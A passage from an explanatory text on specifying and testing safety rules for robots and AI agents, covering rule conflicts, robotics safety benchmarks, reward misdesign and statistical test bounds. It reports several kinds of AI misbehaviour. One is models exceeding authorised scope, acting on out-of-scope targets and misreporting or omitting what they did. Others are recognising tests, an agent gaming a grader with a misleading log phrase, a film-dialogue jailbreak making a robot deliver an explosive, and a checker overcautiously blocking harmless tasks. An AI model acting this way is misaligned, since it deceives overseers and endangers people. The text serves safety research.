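These results offer some reassurance that a model can apply a long list of rules. If each of 704 rules independently and wrongly blocked one harmless instruction in a thousand, the list would block about half of all harmless instructions. Accuracy would then be at most 75% on a test with equal numbers of harmless and undesirable instructions, well below the 85.1% in the table. But the model judged only one instruction at a time, whereas a planner has to apply the rules while working out how to complete a task. If it failed to apply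 a relevant rule in 1% of steps, 18% of twenty-step tasks would contain at least one such mistake.

Length also has practical drawbacks. The best-scoring constitution has nearly 300,000 characters, about as many as a short novel. The model has to read it for every check, and people have to review it. A set of 32 amended rules has only 12,545 characters and averaged 82.3% over the two tests, compared with 84.3% for the longest constitution. For a robot that has to react quickly, the shorter list is the better choice.

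### When rules conflict

In Asimov's story *Runaround*, a robot has to fetch fuel from a dangerous place. The rule to obey orders sends it towards the fuel, the rule to protect itself drives it away, and it ends up running in circles. The rules are ranked, but the ranking resolves the conflict only when a person walks into danger and the highest rule takes over.

A designer can resolve a conflict by ranking the rules, adding an exception or leaving it to the model's judgement. Ranking becomes harder as the list grows, because 128 rules form 8,128 pairs. At one minute per pair, a person would need about 135 hours to check them all for conflicts, and some conflicts involve three rules. The automatic procedure avoids some of this work by rejecting rules that conflict with earlier ones. However, it can then reject the more important of two conflicting rules because that rule came second.

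Exceptions can create new conflicts, and Sermanet and colleagues report that repeated amendment also makes separate rules increasingly similar. They leave detecting conflicts across a whole constitution to future work. They also argue that interpreting rules takes common sense. In a live demonstration, their checking model did not allow someone to cut a banana, because one rule protected fragile items, or an egg, because another protected living things. Blocking the banana was plainly a mistake, but people disagree about the egg, so no general amendment can suit every household.

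The most useful safeguard for a household robot is a safe action that no rule forbids. If "never leave a lit stove unattended" conflicts with "go to anyone who calls for help", the robot can turn off the stove and then go. The rules must allow this, so they can't include a ban on touching hot appliances.

### Rules about the robot's own limits

Some safety rules depend on the robot's body. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models follow such rules in ASIMOV-2.0, a successor to the first ASIMOV benchmark. In one example, the prompt gives the robot's lifting limits as 10 kilograms with one arm and 20 with both. The model then sees a picture and must point to the objects the robot can safely lift. Pointing to any forbidden object counts as a violation.

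On the 164 test images, the violation rate ranged from 38.6% to 75%, depending on the model. The tests included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, the leading models of September 2025. These three identified the likely injury in a written scenario with an average accuracy of 92.3%, so they did not generally lack knowledge of danger. Connecting a written limit to the weight, shape or balance of an object in a picture was harder.

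The models were also less reliable with video. GPT-5's accuracy in recognising risks was 40% lower than with text, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27% lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, but when asked for the last moment at which a robot could have prevented an injury, it was wrong by an average of 0.75 seconds, which is long enough for a toddler to pull down a tablecloth. Smaller models generally scored lower still, which matters because a robot often needs a small, fast model that runs on its own computer.

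These models are now more than a year old. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced another successor benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, to test how a robot's planning model coordinates safety measures and resolves uncertainty. According to IT Brief UK, the company describes Gemini Robotics ER 2 as its safest robotics model so far on ASIMOV-2.0, which it also developed.

*Inspect Robots* (2026) tested six newer models by giving them control of a two-armed robot and four unsafe instructions. In most trials, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused to mutilate a human-shaped object. This instruction is obviously objectionable, so refusing it is weak evidence that the models would notice a subtle hazard. Refusing in most trials would also be far too unreliable if the object were a person.

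People can also persuade a model to break its rules. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) describes how researchers got a chatbot to have a robot deliver an explosive device by presenting their instructions as film dialogue. The article therefore recommends combining written rules with checks at several stages and training on safety data. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's report on an earlier robotics model, likewise describes combining reasoning about safety with low-level systems such as collision avoidance.

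*LEASH* (2026) puts three checks around a language-model planner, and the planner and checks all use the same safety policy. This keeps them consistent, and an engineer has to correct a rule only once. The checks protect against a planner that ignores a rule, but if the policy omits a hazard, neither the planner nor the checks have a rule against it. Protecting against that hazard requires a check with a different source of information, such as a gas sensor.

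### Training a model against written rules

Besides putting the rules in a prompt, a designer can use them to train the model. Sermanet and colleagues describe *Constitutional AI*, in which a language model uses a list of principles to criticise and revise answers. The revisions show which answers are preferable, and these preferences replace human judgements in training. A grader could similarly check each of a robot's plans against the safety rules and lower the reward for any violation.

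Jindal and colleagues trained models to reason about physical limits before answering, first with supervised examples that included the reasoning and then with reinforcement learning. The trained models outperformed all the leading models of the time on the team's safety tests. The instructions used in training included the limits, so the models learned to apply whatever limits they received instead of memorising one fixed list. HazardWorld's interpreter had the same advantage, but these models started with far more knowledge of the world.

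The result suggests that training can make written rules more effective than prompting alone does, but the researchers generated their own training data for the kind of task they tested, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the questions. Pointing to the right object in a picture is also much easier than obeying the same limit throughout a long task.

A reinforcement learning agent can also learn to exploit a grader's mistakes. Suppose the laboratory robot saves two minutes, worth 2 points, by not rinsing a flask that held bleach. The grader reads the robot's log and deducts 20 points if it finds that the robot skipped the rinse. If the grader catches 95% of violations, the robot loses an average of 19 points by skipping the rinse, so it rinses. But suppose the grader catches only 5% when the log contains the phrase "flask ready for use". The average penalty is then 1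 point, so a robot that writes this phrase gains 1 point overall by skipping the rinse.

During early training, the robot may rarely use that phrase, so the grader would still catch about 95% of violations in a test on those logs. As training continues, the robot shifts towards violations that the grader misses, and the grader's accuracy falls. The designer can make it harder for the robot to exploit these gaps by giving the grader evidence that the robot does not write, such as a water meter reading. For rules that a program can check exactly, like the order of cooling and pouring, an automaton is a better grader than a language model.

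### Language models in the chemistry laboratory

Laboratory hazards are often hard to see. *LABSHIELD* (2026), a benchmark for safety in scientific laboratories, gives transparent glassware as an example and notes that the consequences of a mistake are typically irreversible. It tests whether models can recognise hazards and make safe decisions at different levels of risk. The models answer questions about images from several cameras, but no robot acts on their answers.

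A robot can make the correct decision and still move unsafely. *Labference* (2026) measures the two separately in a task where a robot has to bring a balance to a target weight. If the target is 200 grams and the balance reads 150, the robot should add 50 grams. A system controlled by a GPT model selected the right weight in all ten trials but completed only eight, partly because it dropped objects. Some vision–language–action models moved a weight successfully but chose the wrong one. Either failure could be dangerous with reagents, so a high score on written safety questions covers only part of the risk.

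Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Chemist Eye*, used two small vision–language models, LLaVA-7B and LLaVA-Phi3, to monitor a real laboratory with three mobile robots. For safety, they tested the system on recorded camera data. The better model was 97.5% accurate at recognising whether a worker was wearing a lab coat and 97% accurate at recognising possible accidents.

The wording of the question made a large difference. When LLaVA-Phi3 had to answer yes or no to whether the person was wearing a lab coat, its accuracy was 74%. Accuracy reached 97.5% when the system asked three questions, including what the person was wearing, and searched the answers for words such as "coat". When a question about accidents listed six postures, 93% of the answers did not follow the required format. The designer therefore has to test the exact wording as well as the model. The three questions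 about the coat took 3.65 seconds, during which a robot moving at half a metre per second would travel 1.8 metres.

The models did much worse when they had to decide where the robots should go after an accident or fire. Without a list of possible positions, they succeeded in 30 of 80 trials. When the researchers drew safety zones around the danger and gave the models only the positions outside them, they succeeded in 63 of 80, or 79%. The 95% in the paper's summary comes from the better results with this filtered list, not from the average over both models and both kinds of map.

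Most of the improvement here came from an ordinary program that removed the unsafe positions, though newer models may read the maps better. Even with the filtered list, the tested models sometimes chose positions that did not exist or were too close to the danger. A program could prevent both errors by rejecting any answer that was not on the list. That would leave only one of the three errors that Munguia-Galeano and colleagues counted, which is robots blocking one another.

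## Testing a safety specification

A designer can find some faults in a safety specification by calculation, before training an agent on it. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) propose eight checks for reward functions, most of which need no training. They applied the checks to 19 publications on self-driving cars and examined ten closely, usually after asking the researchers for missing details.

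| Check | What to look for | Result or example from driving |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Rewards for a way of behaving instead of an outcome | 13 of 19 publications, for example with a penalty for changing lanes |
| Preference order | Two runs that people rank one way and the reward ranks the other way | 7 of 9 reward functions rank a crash above staying parked |
| Indifference point | The accident rate at which acting earns no more than doing nothing | All 9 tolerate more crashes than a drunk teenager would have |
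| Learnable loophole | Bad behaviour that earns a trained agent more reward | A racing car that always stays in the middle of the track |
| Missing attribute | An outcome that matters but has no term | Passengers' comfort |
| Redundant attribute | Two terms that measure the same outcome | Penalties for both collisions and repair costs |
| Trial-and-error design | Weights adjusted until one agent behaves well | All 8 publications whose authors described their process |
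| Incomplete description | No stated discount factor, time step or rule for ending an episode | 9 of 10 publications |

Knox and colleagues treat the last four rows as warnings, not as proof of a fault.

*Reward shaping* means adding rewards that guide the agent while it learns. It can change which policy is best. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Designers can avoid this by writing the shaping terms separately and using a method that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. Knox and colleagues closely examined ten publications. Eight used shaping, but none of the eight explicitly separated it from the true reward.

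To check the preference order, they compared a car that crashes halfway through its trip with one that never leaves its parking space. The reward in *CARLA* (2017), as they describe it, gives 1 point per metre of progress and deducts at most 0.00002 points for collision damage. A car that crashes after 500 metres therefore earns about 500 points, and a parked car earns none. The crash ends the episode, so the car loses the reward for the rest of the trip, but it still scores far higher than the parked car. The same check would have shown that the household robot's penalty of 0.2 for breaking the vase was too small.

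### Indifference points

A reward function that ranks a crash below staying parked may still reward driving that causes far too many crashes. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 100 per collision, while a parked car earns nothing. Driving then scores higher than parking whenever the car averages more than 100 kilometres between collisions. At the break-even rate of one collision per 100 kilometres, someone who drives 15,000 kilometres a year would have 150 collisions.

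Knox and colleagues calculate this *indifference point* from three runs, using

$$G_{\text{parked}}=p\,G_{\text{success}}+(1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

where each $G$ is the undiscounted return of a run and $p$ is the fraction of trips that succeed. For a 10-kilometre trip, a success earns 10 points and a crash halfway earns $5-100=-95$. Solving for $p$ gives 0.905, or 9.5 successful trips per crash. Those trips cover 95 kilometres and the failed one covers 5, which again makes 100.

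Under the most cautious of the nine reward functions, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 and still be acceptable. Knox and colleagues estimate that such a driver is 37 times as likely to crash as a sober one of the same age, so the car could crash about 74,000 times as often as the sober teenager. They chose these drivers as rough bounds on what American society accepts, because the United States lets 16-year-olds drive but forbids drunk driving. The human figures count only collisions reported to the police, which makes human drivers look safer than they are, but under-reporting could hardly explain a factor of 2,000. One of the nine reward functions was for a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.

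If the designer wants at most one collision per 500,000 kilometres, the penalty in the example has to be 500,000. An untrained car that crashes every kilometre would then learn to stay parked. Knox and colleagues accept this objection but answer that the designer can start from a policy that already drives well, or raise the collision weight gradually to its true value during training. A lenient penalty may help an agent learn, but it shouldn't be used to judge the finished agent.

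The calculation also applies to the household robot that stayed in the kitchen. With a weight of 1,000 on the vase, deliveries are worthwhile only if the robot breaks fewer than about one vase in 113 trips. It broke one vase in 100 trips, so staying put was the right decision if the owner really thinks one in 113 is the limit.

Choosing the limit is harder for injuries. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, because some of the figures already exist. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation put the value of preventing one death, by slightly reducing many people's risk, at $11.6 million. If a kilometre of travel is worth $1 and earns 1 point, the penalty for a death is 11.6 million points.

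### How experts go wrong

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning design a reward function. The task uses a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, in which it isn't hungry. Each participant chose four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

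One participant gave a reward of 1.0 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1.0 for being both. The best policy under these rewards never goes to eat, because an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 at almost every step, or up to 60 points in an episode. The numbers still look reasonable as ratings of the four conditions. Most participants (83%) rated the conditions one by one in this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

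Booth and colleagues found that 53% of the participants submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task. They computed the best policy directly, which is possible on such a small grid, so poor training can't explain the failures. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 reward functions worked, but with them in opposite corners only 14 did. A designer who tests only one layout could easily miss the fault.

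Trial and error can also fit a reward function too closely to one learning algorithm. Of the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easiest layout, 15 had rejected another that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a lenient definition of overfitting, since the participants needed good results only with the algorithm they had chosen. In a more convincing experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by the agent's score, then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

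The study used a single small task without safety hazards, and most participants were students, so the percentages may not apply to an engineering team. But in a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 practitioners had also used trial and error for their latest reward function. Since penalties are added to task rewards, a designer who changes the algorithm or the discount factor should repeat the safety tests.

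### Reading the trained agent's record

A trained agent's total number of violations can fall even as some risks increase. Suppose retraining reduces the household robot's violations from 100 per thousand deliveries to 60, but while cases of scratched furniture fall from 98 to 52, contacts with people rise from 2 to 8. The designer needs a separate count for each hazard, along with the number of opportunities for it. If contacts then fall from 8 to 4 because the robot enters occupied rooms 50 times instead of 200, the risk of contact per entry has doubled from 4% to 8%.

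Duration matters as well. Safety Gym's cost rate gives the same result for eight unsafe steps in a row as for eight scattered ones. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, illustrate the problem with two runs that have similar total costs. In one, the agent spends eight consecutive steps in a forbidden zone, and in the other never more than three. For a batch of episodes they calculate

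$$\text{MCC}=\max_{\tau}\frac{d_\tau}{l_\tau}$$

where $d_\tau$ is the longest unbroken violation in episode $\tau$ and $l_\tau$ is the length of the episode. In episodes of 50 steps, the two runs would score 0.16 and 0.06. The average over many batches is the *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* (EMCC). Eckel and colleagues calculate it separately for each third of training, so that a cautious final policy can't conceal a reckless start.

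One reason to prefer brief violations is that touching the edge of a forbidden zone teaches the agent where the edge is. That is reasonable in a simulator, but not when the agent would be touching a person's skin. Dividing violation time by episode length can also mislead. Eight seconds of chlorine exposure scores 0.16 in a 50-second episode and 0.008 in a 1,000-second one, though the chemist breathes the same amount. For the laboratory robot, seconds of exposure and peak concentration would be more useful measures. For a collision, peak force matters more than duration.

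Some patterns of behaviour suggest that the specification is wrong. Knox and colleagues recommend estimating the return of a run that contains the suspicious behaviour, then changing the run just enough to remove that behaviour and estimating the return again. If the original run has a higher return, the specification probably has a loophole.

If a robot stands still instead of making deliveries, the designer can steer it through several careful deliveries by remote control and add up the rewards for each. If the average total is less than the robot gets for standing still, the penalties are too large for the risk that remains even with careful driving. If the average is higher, the robot has failed to learn a behavior that the rewards favor.

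A robot that crashes at the start of every episode may be following the optimal policy for its reward. Suppose the robot loses 0.5 points per step, gains 10 for a delivery that takes 60 steps, and loses 15 for hitting a wall, which ends the episode. A delivery then has a return of −20, while hitting the wall at step 2 has a return of −16, so the robot heads for the wall. Knox and colleagues also describe agents that repeatedly collect a reward for progress by travelling in circles, without reaching the goal.

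A gap in a sensor's coverage is harder to find, because the agent's record shows no violations. The laboratory robot might learn to pour in a corner where the air flow carries vapour away from the gas sensor. To detect this, the designer needs a second instrument that is not used in training. A constant difference between the two instruments' readings may only mean that one is badly calibrated, but a difference that grows during training probably means that the robot is exploiting the gap.

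### What a clean record proves

Suppose the robot completes 1,000 test deliveries without a violation. If the true rate of violations is $q$ per delivery, the probability of such a record is $(1-q)^{1000}$. This falls to 5% at $q=0.003$, so the designer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%. For $n$ clean runs, the bound is

$$q\le 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A bound of 1 in 100,000 therefore requires about 300,000 runs without a violation. At five minutes per delivery, one robot would need 25,000 hours, or nearly three years without a break. If one violation occurs, the designer needs about 474,000 runs for the same bound.

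The bound depends on the runs being independent and resembling real use. If the 1,000 deliveries took place in ten kitchens and the danger depends mainly on the layout, the designer has effectively tested only ten cases. A clean record then shows only that fewer than about 26% of kitchens are dangerous. Undetected violations also weaken the bound, which doubles to 0.6% if the sensors miss half of all violations.

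A test record with no violations also applies only to the policy tested, so the count has to restart after any further training. This matters because, in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, optimising an incomplete objective can improve outcomes at first and do harm later.

Staging the hazard can make tests much more efficient. If a toddler is near the robot's path on one delivery in 100, then 1,000 ordinary deliveries include only about ten encounters. If the designer instead stages an encounter with a dummy on all 1,000, a record of no failures bounds the risk at 0.3% per encounter. The risk from such encounters is then below 0.003% per ordinary delivery, or about 1 in 33,000. This figure covers only the staged hazard and relies on the estimate of one encounter in 100 deliveries.

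### Testing every pair of conditions

Staged tests bring back the problem of combinations. With four conditions and three possible values for each, the household robot has $3^4=81$ situations to test. A *covering array* is a smaller set of tests in which every pair of values still occurs at least once. For these four conditions, nine tests are enough:

| Test | Load | Destination | Light | Person nearby |
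|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cup | Bare table | Bright | Nobody |
| 2 | Cup | Shelf | Dim | Adult |
| 3 | Cup | Tablecloth | Dark | Toddler |
| 4 | Laundry | Bare table | Dim | Toddler |
| 5 | Laundry | Shelf | Dark | Nobody |
| 6 | Laundry | Tablecloth | Bright | Adult |
| 7 | Soup | Bare table | Dark | Adult |
| 8 | Soup | Shelf | Bright | Toddler |
| 9 | Soup | Tablecloth | Dim | Nobody |

Any two columns contain all nine combinations of their values. For example, each destination appears once with soup and once with a toddler. There are 54 pairs of values and each test covers six, so covering them all takes at least nine tests.

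The number of tests saved by covering pairs instead of all combinations grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, but six tests can cover every pair of settings. A hundred conditions have about $10^{30}$ combinations, but ten tests can cover every pair.

The array misses some hazards that need three conditions. Soup, a tablecloth and a toddler never occur together in the nine tests, although each pair does, so the designer would not see the toddler pull the soup down. The nine tests cover 36 of the 108 possible triples. Covering all 108 takes 27 tests, only a third of the full 81. A designer could use the small array for most conditions and add tests by hand for triples known or suspected to be hazardous.

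The reduction in tests is smaller when conditions have many values. In the laboratory, the designer wants to cover all 1,225 reagent pairs, so each pair needs its own test. But the designer can vary the temperature and the task from one test to the next instead of running all 36,750 cases. Each pair is then tested at only one of the three temperatures, so the tests would probably miss two-thirds of the pairs that are dangerous in only one temperature band.

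One run per test isn't enough when chance affects the outcome. Repeating each of the nine household tests 300 times takes 2,700 runs and, if none of them has a violation, bounds the violation rate in each situation at about 1%.

### Holding out combinations

A robot can pass all these tests simply because it practised the same situations during training. To find out whether it has learned a general rule, the designer has to test it on situations left out of training. HazardWorld's held-out sentences were only rewordings of familiar constraints. A harder test is to hold out a hazard that combines familiar parts in a new way.

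For the laboratory robot, the designer could hold out 16 of the 78 combinations of reactivity groups from training. Each group should still appear in training, paired with other groups. The split has to be by combination, not by run. Otherwise the robot may train on hydrochloric acid with bleach and be tested on sulphuric acid with bleach, which is the same combination of groups. The designer then compares the violation rates for trained and held-out combinations. If they are 0.5% and 0.6%, the robot has probably learned something general, but if they are 0.5% and 30%, it has mostly learned the individual combinations.

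The held-out set must include dangerous combinations, and the task must give the robot an incentive to use them. If only one combination in 20 is dangerous, a random set of 16 contains fewer than one on average, and a robot with no safety training could pass. Even if the robot safely handles 16 well-chosen combinations, the sample is so small that up to about 17% of similar combinations could still cause a failure.

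A held-out set also becomes a less reliable test each time the designer looks at the results. A designer who adds a penalty after every failure on the set is in effect training on it. Keeping a second set unopened until the design is final avoids this problem.

### A limit on everything outside the task

Some specifications contain a general limit, such as "use only the systems you have permission to use". Testers can't list everything it forbids, but they can set tasks that an agent could finish more easily by exceeding its permission, and compare a record of its actions with what it was allowed to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a group of tests headed "Obeying Restrictions", which cover respecting automatic review, respecting warnings, and declining to exploit a *honeypot* (a deliberately planted temptation) during difficult problems.

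In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it relied on external tools when this was unsafe. Neither account says how often the model behaved this way, so they don't show how far it fell short.

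Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its scope while letting it push through obstacles. A test that scored only completed tasks would have recorded the improvement. A test that relied on the model's own account could have missed the violations, because the model misreported its actions.

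Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had found a similar problem in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In simulated cybersecurity tasks, the model sometimes acted against targets outside its scope even when its instructions put everything unlisted off limits. In some cases it first reasoned that an action was out of scope, then went ahead on the grounds that the action was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model may have recognised the simulation. Still, clearer instructions would not have helped in the cases where the model had already identified the limit.

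OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had recently resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access, which enforces one limit from outside the model. The system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new model performs similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but is more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI is investigating the omissions and that the model showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

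That last finding weakens any statistical bound, because a clean test record is informative only if the agent behaves the same way in use. Suppose an agent recognises 90% of tests and always obeys the rules in those. Only 100 of a thousand clean runs then show how it ordinarily behaves, so the bound rises from 0.3% to about 3%. Testers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real work. The system card for GPT-6 Astra includes a forecast of misaligned behaviour based on simulating OpenAI's internal use of its coding tool, Codex.
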